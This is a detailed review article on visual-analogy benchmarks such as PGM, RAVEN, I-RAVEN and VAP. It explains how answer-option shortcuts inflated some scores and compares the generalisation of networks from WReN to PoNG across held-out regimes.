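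Other researchers took up the dataset quickly, but most tested their networks only in the neutral regime, where scores have since reached 99.1%. *Advancing Generalization Across a Variety of Abstract Visual Reasoning Tasks* (Małkiński and Mańdziuk, 2025) compares seven networks across all the regimes, and none scores above 16.9% on held-out shape-colour.

All of the PGM puzzles come from the same 29 triples and use a single page layout. According to Mitchell, Zhang and colleagues argued in 2019 that such a large and uniform dataset could make mere fitting look like reasoning. This is a problem above all in the neutral regime, where a high score could come from learning PGM's particular pictures very thoroughly. Zhang and colleagues responded by generating RAVEN, a smaller and more varied dataset.

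## RAVEN and the visual analogy dataset: how the wrong answers affect what is learned

*RAVEN* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of 70,000 generated puzzles, fewer than a hundredth of the number in PGM. Networks soon appeared to outperform people on them. Other researchers then found that a network could choose the right answer without seeing the grid, because of how the generator made the wrong answers. At about the same time as RAVEN, a team at DeepMind published a visual analogy dataset with a similar problem, along with a way of making wrong answers that forced networks to use the rules.

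### Seven layouts and a rule for every attribute

RAVEN's puzzles come in seven layouts, with 10,000 puzzles each. Training uses 42,000 of them, and validation and testing use 14,000 each.

| Layout | What each picture shows | People's score |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | One shape | 95.5% |
| 2 × 2 grid | Up to four shapes | 81.8% |
| 3 × 3 grid | Up to nine shapes | 79.5% |
| Left-right | Two shapes side by side | 86.4% |
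| Up-down | One shape above another | 81.8% |
| Out-in centre | One shape inside another | 86.4% |
| Out-in grid | Up to four shapes inside another | 81.8% |

Pictures in the last four layouts have two parts, and each part follows its own rules. In an up-down puzzle, for example, the upper shape might grow along each row while the lower one takes the same three shades in varying order. The four kinds of rule are constant, progression, distribution of three, and arithmetic, in which the third value in a row is the sum or difference of the first two. All the rules run along rows. To add distractions, the generator also rotates shapes at random and sometimes lets the shapes in a group differ.

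Zhang and colleagues report an average of 6.29 rules per RAVEN puzzle, against 1.37 in PGM, but the two averages count different things. RAVEN's 440,000 rule labels work out at four for each part of a picture, and they include constant rules, which keep an attribute the same. Even the centre layout, which always has one shape, gets a rule that the number of shapes stays the same. PGM has no constant rule, so an attribute that never changes adds nothing to its average. RAVEN's puzzles do combine more rules than PGM's, but the difference is smaller than these averages suggest.

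### Who the people were

Unlike the PGM team, Zhang and colleagues measured how well people did. Their participants were college students from a psychology department's pool of volunteers. The students first practised on puzzles with a single layout and only one non-constant rule. They then solved a sample of puzzles from all seven layouts, with more complicated combinations of rules and figures that were easy to see. They got 84.4% of these right.

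This score comes from students who had warmed up on easy cases and didn't have to distinguish small visual differences, so it can't represent people in general. The sample also seems to have been small. Each of the seven layout scores equals a whole number out of 44 (35 for the 3 × 3 grid, 42 for the centre), so there may have been as few as 44 answers per layout. If so, a single answer changed a layout's score by more than two percentage points.

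The networks in the same study did much worse. WReN, the best network on PGM in 2018, scored 14.7% on RAVEN, barely above chance. A plain convolutional network scored 37.0%, and an 18-layer ResNet scored 53.4%. A ResNet with an added module that used labels describing the structure of each picture did best, at 59.6%. Zhang and colleagues also wrote a conventional program that received each puzzle as symbols, along with the possible rules, and counted the rules each option satisfied. It got every puzzle right, which confirmed that only one option in each puzzle fits all the rules.

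Auxiliary training, which had raised WReN's score on PGM by 14 points, made no difference to WReN on RAVEN and cut the best network's score from 59.6% to 20.7%. The format of the labels may be the cause. As in PGM, the label for a puzzle merges all its rules into one string of zeros and ones. Since nearly every attribute in RAVEN follows some rule, the part of the string that lists the attributes hardly varies from puzzle to puzzle. Małkiński and Mańdziuk found that auxiliary training helps on puzzles of this kind if the label has a separate place for each combination of rule and attribute.

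### A network that beat the students

Nine months after RAVEN, largely the same team introduced the Contrastive Perceptual Inference network, or CoPINet, in *Learning Perceptual Inference by Contrasting* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2019). It scored 91.4% against the students' 84.4%. It beat them in all four layouts with two parts and scored slightly lower in the other three. Other networks followed, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey lists RAVEN scores of up to 94.1%.

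Zhang and colleagues called the comparison between CoPINet and students "inherently unfair", because the students had no training comparable to CoPINet's 42,000 puzzles. To make it fairer, they trained CoPINet on smaller sets. It scored 86.4% with half the puzzles and 44.5% with 658.

CoPINet rests on an idea from psychology and education, that people learn a concept better by comparing cases. It completes the grid with each answer option in turn and computes a set of features for each completed grid. A contrast module then compares these features across the options:

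contrast(a) = F(a) − h( Σ F(a′) )

F(a) denotes the features of the grid completed with option a. The sum runs over all eight options, and h is a small learned function that summarises what they have in common. The module subtracts this summary from the features of each option, which leaves what makes that option different from the rest.

The team then measured how much each component contributed. The bare network, without the contrast module, scored 20.8%. Adding the module raised this to 86.2%, and a training objective that pushed the scores of right and wrong options further apart raised it to 90.0%. Finally, a branch designed to infer the puzzle's rules from the grid added 1.4 points. Zhang and colleagues concluded that contrasting was arguably crucial to reasoning in machines as well as in people. It is odd, though, that comparing the answer options helped so much more than a component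 meant to work out the rules.

### How to find the answer without the puzzle

Hu and colleagues explained this in 2021, and Benny and colleagues reported the same flaw that year. Zhang and colleagues, following Wang and Su, had made each wrong answer by changing one attribute of the right one, which makes the options hard to tell apart. This method also gives the right answer the most common value of every attribute, as in the earlier puzzle with five black circles.

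Suppose the right answer to a centre puzzle is a medium-sized, dark grey pentagon. The generator makes seven wrong options from it, two by changing the type, two by changing the size and three by changing the shade. For each option, the last column shows how many of the eight have the same type, how many have the same size and how many have the same shade, counting the option itself.

| Option | Type | Size | Shade | Options that share its type, size and shade |
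|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Hexagon | Medium | Dark grey | 1 + 6 + 5 = 12 |
| B | Pentagon | Large | Dark grey | 6 + 1 + 5 = 12 |
| C | Pentagon | Medium | White | 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 |
| D | Pentagon | Medium | Dark grey | 6 + 6 + 5 = 17 |
| E | Triangle | Medium | Dark grey | 1 + 6 + 5 = 12 |
| F | Pentagon | Small | Dark grey | 6 + 1 + 5 = 12 |
| G | Pentagon | Medium | Light grey | 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 |
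| H | Pentagon | Medium | Black | 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 |

Option D wins easily, and we found it without knowing anything about the grid. This method works for almost any set of options made this way. If m of the seven wrong options change the shade, the right shade appears in 8 − m options and any other shade in at most m. The right shade is certain to be the most common if m is three or less. It is usually still the most common when m is larger, because the wrong options tend to have different new shades. The method fails only when nearly all the wrong options change the same attribute.

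Małkiński and Mańdziuk report that CoPINet scored 94.2% on RAVEN when it saw only the answer options, and that a context-blind ResNet scored 71.9% on RAVEN, compared with 22.4% on PGM. Wu, Grosse and colleagues (2020), in *The Scattering Compositional Learner*, tested this themselves by blanking out the eight context panels, and CoPINet's score rose from 91.4% to 95.0%.

The flaw in RAVEN's answer options explains most of CoPINet's odd results. CoPINet's contrast module adds up the features of all the options and measures how far each one is from the total, which is almost exactly what is needed to find the option with the most common attributes. On PGM, where the options reveal much less about the answer, the same module raised the score by only nine points. The flaw also makes CoPINet's quick learning on RAVEN look less impressive. It needed 300,000 PGM puzzles to reach 43.9%, roughly what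 it had reached with 658 from RAVEN. The datasets differ in other ways too, but counting common values works in every RAVEN layout, so it shouldn't take many examples to learn.

WReN's failure on RAVEN also makes more sense because it scores each option separately, so it cannot detect which values are common among the eight. The ordinary convolutional network and the ResNet took in all 16 pictures together and could compare the options. Zhang and colleagues attributed WReN's failure to a bias towards grid-like pictures, which may be part of the reason. Wu and colleagues' own network, the Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL), also scores options separately. It got 91.6% on RAVEN, and 12.2% when they blanked out the grid.

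### Two repairs

Hu and colleagues released a corrected dataset, I-RAVEN, which some papers call Balanced-RAVEN. It keeps RAVEN's grids and replaces the answer options. The new generator builds the options as a tree, starting with the right answer and doubling the set three times, changing one attribute of the copies each time. In the example, it would first copy the medium dark grey pentagon and change the copy to a hexagon. It would then copy both options and make the copies large, then copy all four and make those copies white. This gives eight options, one for every combination of pentagon or hexagon, medium or large, and dark grey or white.

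Each value now appears in exactly four options, so counting doesn't help identify the answer. Starting from the large white hexagon and reversing each change would produce the same eight options, so the options don't reveal where the generator started. Context-blind networks fell to chance or close to it, with 12.2% for the ResNet and 14.2% for CoPINet. The design also means that only three attributes vary among the options, so in a layout with two parts, a solver can see which three matter and ignore the rules on the rest.

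Benny and colleagues' corrected version, RAVEN-FAIR, also starts from the right answer, but adds the wrong options one at a time. At each step the generator picks an existing option at random and changes one of its attributes to make a new one. Many wrong options are therefore altered copies of other wrong options, and the right answer is no longer the centre of the whole set. But the right answer has more chances to be copied than any other option because it is there from the start. The chance that the generator picks it is 1 at the first step, 1/2 at the second and so on down to 1/7. On average, 2.6 of the seven wrong options are made directly from the right answer. The right answer still tends to have the more common attribute values, and a context-blind ResNet could use this to score 17.2%. Małkiński and Mańdziuk recommend I-RAVEN for this reason.

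CoPINet originally scored 91.4% on RAVEN, but 46.1% when researchers trained it afresh on I-RAVEN. Wu and colleagues got 46.3% on I-RAVEN, and Małkiński and Mańdziuk got 43.2% in a 2025 comparison. These I-RAVEN scores are well above chance, so CoPINet can evidently learn something about the rules when it needs them to answer. We can't tell from its RAVEN score whether it learned any of this there, because it could answer RAVEN's puzzles without the rules.

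SCL scored 95.0% on I-RAVEN, slightly higher than on RAVEN. WReN also improved, from 14.7% to 23.8%, probably because a wrong option in I-RAVEN can differ from the right one in two or three attributes, which makes it easier to reject for a network that scores options one by one. SCL therefore beat the students' 84.4% without using the flaw, on new puzzles from the generator that had made its training set. The comparison with people is still loose, because the students worked on the original RAVEN options and may also have compared them to find the answer. SCL's 95.0% also doesn't measure how well it would do on rules and attributes it had not trained on. Researchers later made held-out versions of I-RAVEN to test this.

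### Analogies between two rows

RAVEN's wrong answers were so closely related to the right one that a network could identify it from the answer choices alone. Wrong answers can also have too little to do with any rule. *Learning to Make Analogies by Contrasting Abstract Relational Structure* (Hill, Santoro and colleagues, 2019) showed this with a dataset of visual analogy problems, now usually called VAP. Hill and several of his co-authors at DeepMind had made PGM the year before. The CoPINet team knew this work and wanted to get the benefit of contrast by changing the network, without controlling how the data was made.

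Each VAP puzzle is a 2 × 3 grid. The three pictures in the top row follow one of four relations (progression, XOR, OR or AND). The bottom row has two pictures and a gap, which the solver fills from four options, so chance accuracy is 25%. The top row's relation applies to one "domain", such as the number of shapes, and the solver must apply it to the bottom row, usually in a different domain. For instance, if the number of shapes rises along the top row, the lines in the bottom row might get darker. The seven domains are the type and colour of lines, and the type, colour, size, number and position of shapes. In a RAVEN or PGM puzzle, by contrast, a rule applies to the same attribute in every row it governs.

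In this invented example, the first picture in the top row has a vertical line, the second has a horizontal line, and the third has both, so the relation is OR. In the bottom row, the first picture has light and medium grey shapes, and the second has medium and dark grey ones, so under OR the missing picture should have all three shades. The table shows two ways to choose the wrong options.

| | Random wrong options | Contrasting wrong options |
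|---|---|---|
| Right answer | Light, medium and dark (fits OR) | Light, medium and dark (fits OR) |
| Wrong option | Light and black (fits nothing) | Medium only (fits AND) |
| Wrong option | Black only (fits nothing) | Light and dark (fits XOR) |
| Wrong option | Medium and black (fits nothing) | Dark and black (fits progression) |

The random options all concern the shades of shapes, so a solver can't rule any of them out for involving the wrong attribute. But only one completes the bottom row under any of the four relations, so a network that has learned those relations can choose it without looking at the top row. With contrasting options, every choice completes the bottom row under some relation, and only the top row shows that the relation is OR. Hill and colleagues call this learning analogies by contrasting.

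Training a "source-blind" network, which was never shown the top row, confirmed that the random options allowed a shortcut. The network reached 97% accuracy after long training with random wrong options, but with contrasting options it reached 32%, still a little above chance.

### What contrasting changed

For each experiment, Hill and colleagues generated 600,000 puzzles for training, 10,000 for validation and 100,000 for testing. In their main network, which was simple, a four-layer convolutional network processed each picture. A small recurrent network then went through the two rows and one option, picture by picture, and scored the option.

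There were three kinds of out-of-distribution test. The first paired familiar domains in new ways. The team held out seven of the 49 possible pairings of a top-row domain with a bottom-row domain, one for each bottom-row domain. In training, a network might have transferred relations from shape number to line colour and from shape size to shape type, but never from shape size to line colour. The second kind used a new domain, either line type or shape colour, in every test puzzle. The third used new values, with five of each domain's ten values held out as in PGM's interpolation and extrapolation regimes. The extrapolation test used shapes that were darker, larger or more numerous, or had more sides, than any in the training set.

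These are the scores on test puzzles with contrasting options, which are the hardest to solve by a shortcut:

| Test | Trained with random wrong options | Trained with contrasting wrong options |
|---|---|---|
| New pairing of domains | 58% | 83% |
| New domain | About 60% | About 80% |
| Interpolation | 45% | 93% |
| Extrapolation | 43% | 62% |

(The network that scored 62% on extrapolation trained on a mixture of both kinds of option.) The two networks were identical before training, and the pictures in the two rows came from the same generator. The only difference was the three wrong pictures beside each puzzle.

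Training with contrasting options gives a network an advantage on these test puzzles, though, because a network that has learned to ignore the top row can't do well on them. The results were closer on test puzzles with random wrong options. On those puzzles in the new-domain test, the network trained only on contrasting options did somewhat worse than the one trained on random options, and training on both kinds made up most of the difference. On extrapolation puzzles with random options, mixed training scored 45% and ordinary training 44%. Contrasting made the network use the top row but helped it much less with unfamiliar values.

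Hill and colleagues also looked at the network's internal state just before it received an answer option. With contrasting, puzzles that shared a relation formed more distinct clusters, and the average distance between the clusters for different relations was 5.2, compared with 4.4 without contrasting, out of a theoretical maximum of 8. The spread was about 2 in both cases, so this weakly supports their view that contrasting leads a network to represent relations more explicitly.

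To choose contrasting options, the designer has to know the relations in advance, which is possible with generated puzzles but often not elsewhere. Hill and colleagues tested ways to avoid this requirement on a version of the task that uses lists of numbers instead of pictures, and relations such as "the smallest" or "the sum". Networks trained with random wrong answers scored 25%, which is chance, and those trained with hand-made contrasting answers scored 89%. The first alternative was to generate many random answers and train the network only on those the network rated most highly, which raised the score to 77%. The second was to train another network to propose answers that would fool the first, which raised it to 62%. Both methods recover much of the benefit without anyone listing the relations. However, the first relies partly on random answers that happen to fit one of the relations,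 and its score dropped to 43% when the team removed them.

### Does the data matter more than the network?

Hill and colleagues concluded that the choice and presentation of data matter most for analogical reasoning, and that an elaborate network is not needed. In their view, nothing fundamental prevents neural networks from generalising systematically, and careful training can bring out this ability. To support this, they tested four networks on new pairings, using an equal mixture of both kinds of test puzzle.

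| Network | Random wrong options in training | Contrasting wrong options in training |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional and recurrent network | 79% | 90% |
| ResNet-50 | 77% | 82% |
| ResNet-50, scoring options separately | 75% | 89% |
| WReN | 72% | 95% |

Every network did better with contrasting options, by between 5 and 23 points. With random options, the four networks were within 7 points of one another, which is well within the variation between training runs. With contrasting options they were 13 points apart, and WReN went from last place to first. These results support the claim that the data matters, but they count against the claim that the network doesn't, because its design made more difference once the shortcut was gone. A comparison using only random options would have ranked the four networks wrongly.

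Later networks trained on the same dataset with contrasting options offer another test. If the data were nearly all that mattered, they should have improved very little. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025) compare four of them. The first is Hill and colleagues' network. The second is Neural Structure Mapping, a 2022 design that separates perception from reasoning. The third is PredRNet, which Yang, You and colleagues designed in *Neural Prediction Errors enable Analogical Visual Reasoning in Human Standard Intelligence Tests*. It predicts the features of the missing picture and compares them with the options. The fourth is Małkiński and Mańdziuk's own PoNG, which processes the pictures along several parallel paths.

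| Network | New pairing | New domain: line type | New domain: shape colour | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hill and colleagues (2019) | 87% | 76% | 78% | 93% | 62% |
| Neural Structure Mapping (2022) | 88% | 79% | 78% | 93% | 74% |
| PredRNet (2023) | 96% | 82% | 80% | 97% | 72% |
| PoNG (2025) | 98% | 78% | 81% | 98% | 68% |

The average over the five tests rose from 79% to 85% with PredRNet and 84% with PoNG. This is a modest gain for six years of work on network design, and much smaller than the 19 to 48 points gained from contrasting on its most favourable test puzzles. Contrasting did produce the larger improvement, as claimed, and Hill and colleagues were right that a simple network could reach most of the later accuracy. But better networks can still help, because the error rate on new pairings fell from 13% to 2% with no change in the data.

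Extrapolation is the hardest test for all four networks because the new values are outside the range seen in training. The number of missing values is not the problem, since interpolation also trains on only five of the ten values, and PredRNet and PoNG get 97% and 98% on it. Contrasting options and better networks have both helped with extrapolation, but the best score is still only 74%.

The scores on new domains are harder to reconcile with the PGM results. In PGM, WReN scored at chance on rules about shape colour when it had never trained on them, but in VAP a simple network got 78% of shape-colour puzzles right without having trained on relations in that domain. Hill and colleagues suggest that the network could reuse what it had learned about line colour, but PGM's training puzzles also had rules on line colour. Contrasting can't be the whole explanation either, since the network trained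 with random wrong options still reached about 60% on new domains, against 25% for chance. VAP puzzles are simpler, with one relation each and half as many options. Their top row also shows a complete example of the relation, often in a domain that the network knows, whereas PGM's shape-colour puzzles have no such example.

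## Later networks on PGM: high scores on familiar puzzles, near-chance scores on new attributes

WReN solved 62.6% of the neutral PGM puzzles in 2018. Two years later, Jahrens and Martinetz reached 98.0% with a network that kept WReN's central idea of comparing panels in pairs. The best neutral scores have since risen to 99%, and networks have improved even more on puzzles that combine familiar rules in new ways. But scores on the held-out shape-colour and extrapolation puzzles have hardly changed.

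### A 98% network that failed on extrapolation

WReN adds all its pairwise comparisons into one total. Jahrens and Martinetz's Multi-Layer Relation Network (MLRN) adds them up separately for each panel, which gives every panel a new description that includes how it relates to the other eight. The network then compares these descriptions in pairs, for three rounds in all. XOR relates three panels, and from the second round on, a comparison of two panels can draw on information about a third.

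The network solved about 72% of the puzzles with a single colour rule, whether it used one round or three. Jahrens and Martinetz suspected that the convolutional layers were losing the exact shade before the network compared the panels. To test this, they replaced each pixel's single brightness value with a "magnitude encoding" of 20 numbers, each of which peaks at a different brightness, so light and dark greys activate different inputs. Accuracy on colour rules rose to 93.8%, and total accuracy rose from 84.3% to 96.4%. A different training algorithm raised total accuracy further, to 98.0%. That algorithm also let the one-round network solve 91.8% of the colour puzzles without the encoding, so a network can learn the shade from ordinary inputs too if training goes well.

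MLRN had a higher neutral score than WReN but did worse on both other tests. It scored 57.8% on interpolation and 14.9% on extrapolation, compared with WReN's 64.4% and 17.2%. Jahrens and Martinetz had tuned MLRN only for neutral puzzles, and they left open whether tuning it for the other regimes would help.

### Why so few networks have scores in every regime

Many networks don't have even the two extra scores that MLRN has. Małkiński and Mańdziuk's survey lists 32 results on PGM. Nine cover all eight regimes, and these come from only four networks, trained in different ways. Another eight cover at least one regime besides neutral, and the remaining 15 cover only neutral. Małkiński and Mańdziuk worry that researchers are not using PGM to measure generalisation, which was its purpose.

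They attribute this partly to the size of the dataset. Each regime has its own 1.2 million training puzzles, so scoring a network on all eight regimes requires training it eight times. MLRN took 27 hours to train on four graphics cards, so eight regimes would take nine days, not counting any search for good settings. Wu and colleagues said they tested only the neutral regime because of the dataset's size. *Beyond Task-Specific Reasoning* (2025), which proposes a single generative network for several kinds of visual puzzle, also uses only the neutral regime.

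Even teams that test every regime tend to train only once per regime, as Zhao, Xu and Si (2024) did in *Learning Visual Abstract Reasoning through Dual-Stream Networks*. A gap of a few points between two networks may therefore be due to random variation between training runs.

### SCL: the same small network for every attribute

The Scattering Compositional Learner (SCL) is the smallest network whose size the survey lists, with about 137,000 weights compared with WReN's 1.2 million. Like WReN, it puts each answer option in the empty corner in turn and scores each completed grid.

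SCL first uses a small convolutional network to turn each of the nine panels into a list of 80 numbers. It then splits each list into ten groups of eight, passes every group through the same small network, and joins the results into a new list of 80. Ideally, each number in the new list describes one attribute of one object, such as the size of a shape.

SCL then groups the first numbers from the nine lists into a set of nine, one per panel, and does the same for each position up to the eightieth. Another small network, which we call the rule network, turns each set into five numbers that describe how the nine are related. The 80 sets give 400 numbers, which a final network converts into the score.

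SCL applies the same rule network to all 80 sets of nine numbers, without indicating whether a set represents sizes or shades. Wu and colleagues argue that this pushes the network to learn progression in general, because the same weights must handle both "getting darker" and "getting bigger". When they removed the sharing, SCL could not learn the task. In an SCL trained on RAVEN puzzles, they found a unit that tracks size. Its value is about 5 for the smallest shapes and falls by about 2.5 with each step up in size, so steadily growing shapes produce evenly spaced values.

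On held-out triples, where a familiar rule applies to a familiar attribute for the first time, the network scored 23.0%, only four points more than WReN, although its shared rule network ought to help. One possible reason is that sharing the rule network doesn't determine how the earlier layers encode each attribute. Suppose the progression on shape colour is one of the seven held-out triples. The other rules on shape colour are XOR, OR, AND and consistent union, all of which require only knowing whether two shades are the same. Training then doesn't reward the network for ordering the greys. Without that order, the rule network can't find a progression in them, however well it has learned progressions in size.

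### DRNet: two encoders for each picture

Zhao and colleagues based their Dual-stream Reasoning Network (DRNet) on an influential neuroscience hypothesis that the brain works out what an object is and where it is along two separate pathways. DRNet passes every picture through two streams. One is a convolutional network that builds up local features. The other is a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into 16 square patches and repeatedly updates the description of each patch using all the others, so it can relate distant parts of the picture from its first layer.

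Each stream produces 400 numbers per picture, and a learned layer merges the resulting 800 numbers into 400. DRNet stacks the merged lists for the eight context panels and one answer option. Further convolutional layers condense the stack to 1,024 numbers, and a small network turns these into a score for that option. DRNet has 24.6 million weights and trains without rule labels.

Zhao and colleagues tested variants of the network on familiar I-RAVEN puzzles and on PGM's held-out attribute pairs.

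| Version | I-RAVEN | Held-out attribute pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional stream only | 95.5% | 62.9% |
| Transformer stream only | 87.5% | 72.3% |
| Two convolutional streams | 98.2% | 73.8% |
| Two transformer streams, one of them small | 87.5% | 92.6% |
| DRNet | 97.6% | 93.7% |

On I-RAVEN alone, the transformer seems nearly useless and the version with two convolutional streams looks best of the five. On held-out attribute pairs, however, that version is 20 points behind DRNet. Some of the difference may come from the puzzles themselves, since the comparison mixes two datasets. Still, this is another case in which scores on familiar puzzles would have led a designer to the wrong choice. The version with two transformers does almost as well as DRNet on the held-out pairs without any division into "what" and "where". This suggests that the gain comes from having a transformer and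 a second stream, and that the analogy with the brain is not needed to explain it.

### MRNet and PredRNet

Benny and colleagues, who made RAVEN-FAIR, designed MRNet. It encodes each panel at three resolutions and compares the three panels in each row or column together, whereas WReN compares panels in pairs.

PredRNet's basic unit combines the descriptions of the eight context panels into a predicted description of the missing panel, then subtracts the prediction from the description of an answer option to get the prediction error. It passes the error and the context to another unit of the same kind, which predicts again. PredRNet repeats this three times before a classifier computes the option's score.

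*Neural Prediction Errors as a Unified Cue for Abstract Visual Reasoning* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2025; in print February 2026) extends the same team's work on PredRNet. Adding a single prediction unit to an image encoder and classifier raised the neutral PGM score by about 50 points. Replacing the subtraction that computes the prediction error with an addition lowered accuracy on RAVEN-style puzzles, which supports their view that the error itself matters. The errors also shrank during training, although the training loss did not explicitly penalise them. Yang and colleagues compare this to the way dopamine signals decrease as animals learn.

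### PoNG: filters for rows and pairs of rows

Małkiński and Mańdziuk designed PoNG (Pathways of Normalized Group Convolution) to generalise, and built the puzzle's row structure into it. The network turns each of the nine panels in a completed grid into a list of numbers labelled with the panel's position, then passes the lists together through three reasoning blocks. Each block adds up the outputs of four parallel paths.

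Two of the paths work on all nine panels at once. One combines the panels' values at each position in the lists, and the other also takes in neighbouring positions. Another path splits the stack into the three rows, applies the same filters to each row, and adds the results. The last path does this with pairs of rows, which is useful because a rule has to hold in both. On the two grouped paths, PoNG also rescales the values in each group relative to one another, a kind of normalisation that Taylor Webb and colleagues introduced in 2020 to help networks extrapolate. Subtracting each group's average should make a row of dark shapes and a row of light ones more alike.

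PoNG is also trained to identify the rules in each puzzle. Unlike the labels in the 2018 experiment, its rule labels have a separate position for each combination of rule, object and attribute. On I-RAVEN, the labels mattered more than the paths. The full network scored 95.9%, and accuracy fell to 79.7% without rule labels, compared with 92.8% without the other two paths and 95.6% without the grouped paths. Małkiński and Mańdziuk ran these comparisons only on RAVEN-style puzzles, so it is less clear which part accounts for PoNG's results on PGM.

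### Scores in all eight regimes

These are the test scores of six networks, with the year in which each first appeared.

| Regime | WReN (2018) | SCL (2020) | MRNet (2021) | PredRNet (2023) | DRNet (2024) | PoNG (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 62.6% | 87.1% | 93.4% | 97.4% | 99.1% | 98.1% |
| Held-out triple pairs | 41.9% | 76.6% | 55.3% | 67.8% | 78.1% | 97.7% |
| Held-out attribute pairs | 27.2% | 79.6% | 38.4% | 63.4% | 93.7% | 92.1% |
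| Interpolation | 64.4% | 56.0% | 68.1% | 70.5% | 83.8% | 75.2% |
| Held-out triples | 19.0% | 23.0% | 25.9% | 23.4% | 48.8% | 46.1% |
| Held-out line-type | 14.4% | 14.1% | 30.1% | 27.3% | 27.9% | 16.9% |
| Extrapolation | 17.2% | 19.8% | 19.2% | 19.7% | 22.2% | 19.9% |
| Held-out shape-colour | 12.5% | 12.6% | 16.9% | 13.1% | 13.1% | 12.6% |

SCL and PoNG trained with rule labels, while WReN, PredRNet and DRNet trained without them. On held-out attribute pairs, SCL scored 40.8% without the labels and 79.6% with them. The labels aren't essential for a high score, though, since DRNet scored 93.7% without them.

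The two regimes that hold out pairs show the largest gains. Their test puzzles contain new combinations of parts that the network was trained on separately. PoNG's score on held-out triple pairs is less than half a point below its neutral score, even though all of the held-out puzzles have at least two rules and most neutral puzzles have one. PoNG seems to solve puzzles with two familiar rules just as well when those rules never occurred together in training.

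In the held-out shape-colour test, a rule applies to an attribute that never followed any rule in training. Over six years of new designs, scores rose from 12.5% to 13.1%, excluding MRNet's 16.9%. On extrapolation, where the test uses sizes and shades outside the trained range, the best of the six networks scores five points higher than WReN.

The networks fail on new kinds of puzzles even though they learn the training puzzles well. SCL solved 99.1% of the validation puzzles in the extrapolation regime and 98.3% in the shape-colour regime, but only 19.8% and 12.6% of the test puzzles. Generalisation can also be measured by the share of its validation margin over chance that a network keeps on the test puzzles. With rule labels, SCL kept much more of its margin than WReN on puzzles that recombined what the networks had learned, with 88% against 64% on held-out attribute pairs and 84% against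 71% on held-out triple pairs. It kept only slightly more on puzzles that required something new, with 14% against 11% on held-out triples and 8% against 4% on extrapolation.

Scores on held-out triples fall between these cases. The rule and the attribute are both familiar, but the rule has never applied to that attribute. DRNet and PoNG solve almost half of these puzzles, about twice as many as the older networks, so they can transfer a rule between attributes some of the time. The results on held-out line-type are less clear, because three networks score between 27% and 30% while the others stay close to chance. A network has to detect lines to learn rules about their colour, and perhaps it retains some information about their type.

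### The newest results

Later networks solve almost all neutral puzzles. *Triple-CFN* (2024) reports accuracies between 97.7% and 99.3% for different versions of one network. *Funny-Valen-Tine* (2024) reports 99.0% without rule labels and 99.4% with them.

Yang and colleagues report that PredRNet averages 60.4% over the eight regimes, 2.1 points more than DRNet, with 1.27 million weights compared with DRNet's 24.6 million. The 2023 scores in the table average 47.8%, so this is a considerable improvement for a small network. But the average is weak evidence about new attributes, because a network that solved every puzzle in the neutral, interpolation and two pair regimes and guessed in the other four would average 56.3%.

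They also trained a version without labels for the correct answers. It treats the first two rows of a puzzle as an example that follows the rules, and makes counterexamples by replacing the last picture in the second row with one of the answer options. At test time, it chooses the option with the smallest prediction error. This version did better than WReN on held-out triples and held-out line-type, and about as well on extrapolation.

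Song and Yuan (2025), in *Johnny*, address a problem with training on only seven wrong options per puzzle. A network learns to reject pictures like those but may accept others that are just as wrong, and listing every possible wrong picture isn't practical. Their network builds a dictionary of 256 picture parts and learns to give a low score to the parts that don't belong in the right answer. They report that adding the dictionary improves the network's performance on Raven-style puzzles.

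### Why extrapolation fails

Barrett and colleagues suggested in 2018 that WReN may be unable to perceive values outside its training range. It may instead perceive them but never have learned the rule separately from the values. The training puzzles in this regime use five of the ten sizes. Five ordered sizes allow only four evenly spaced rising sequences (1-2-3, 2-3-4, 3-4-5 and 1-3-5), so a network could memorise the sequences without learning what they have in common. It would then fail on 7-8-9 even if it perceived all three sizes.

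The high interpolation scores fit both explanations, since a size between two familiar ones is easy to perceive and also resembles a memorised case. MLRN's trouble with colour shows that perception can be the weak point even on familiar puzzles. Jahrens and Martinetz also suspect that the layers describing each picture overfit, because extra rounds of comparison did little for generalisation. PoNG scored 19.9% despite normalisation meant to help with extrapolation. This is expected if the fault lies in perception, because PoNG normalises after encoding the pictures, and rescaling can't restore information the encoder has lost.

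One way to separate the explanations is to check whether a trained network represents the values left out of its training. Wu and colleagues fitted a linear formula that reads the attributes of shapes from SCL's internal numbers. On familiar RAVEN puzzles, the formula was right 99.4% of the time in the centre layout and 79.8% in the 3 × 3 grid. An experimenter could fit such a formula on the half of the sizes used in training and test it on the other half. If it still gave the right sizes, the network would be perceiving them correctly and failing when it applies the rules.

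Another way is to skip the pictures and give the comparing layers the exact sizes and shades as numbers, training them on the lower half of the range and testing them on the upper half. Perception could not cause a failure on this test. The experimenter could also freeze the comparing layers and retrain only the image encoder on pictures from the full range. If the extrapolation score then rose to the level of the validation score, the frozen layers must have learned a general rule.

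Slot-Abstractor, a 2024 network that splits pictures into objects, comes closest to such a test. Yang and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it first trains, without answers, on the neutral regime's pictures, which contain the full range of sizes and shades. It scored 39.3% on extrapolation, well above the other networks, which suggests that seeing the values beforehand helps. But it also differs from them in other ways, so a proper test would compare Slot-Abstractor with and without this first training stage. On held-out shape-colour, where the ordinary training puzzles already contain every shade, it scored 14.3%.

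## Holding out attributes, rules and layouts in RAVEN-style puzzles

On PGM, networks score close to chance on puzzles that require a rule about shape colour if they never trained on one. This could be a general weakness of the networks, or it could be related to PGM, which has a single page layout and mostly one rule per puzzle. RAVEN-style puzzles have seven layouts and a rule for every attribute. Training on them takes only 42,000 puzzles, so researchers can train many networks, several times each.

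### Training on one layout and testing on another

One way to test generalisation is to train a network on one of the seven layouts and test it on the others. Zhang and colleagues did this when they introduced RAVEN in 2019, and Steven Spratley and colleagues did it in 2020. Małkiński and Mańdziuk (2025), in *A-I-RAVEN and I-RAVEN-Mesh*, point out that the pictures change in such a test but the rules and attributes stay the same. The test therefore mainly measures perception. A network trained on one shape in the centre and tested on two shapes side by side has to find the shapes in new places, but it can apply the rules it has already learned.

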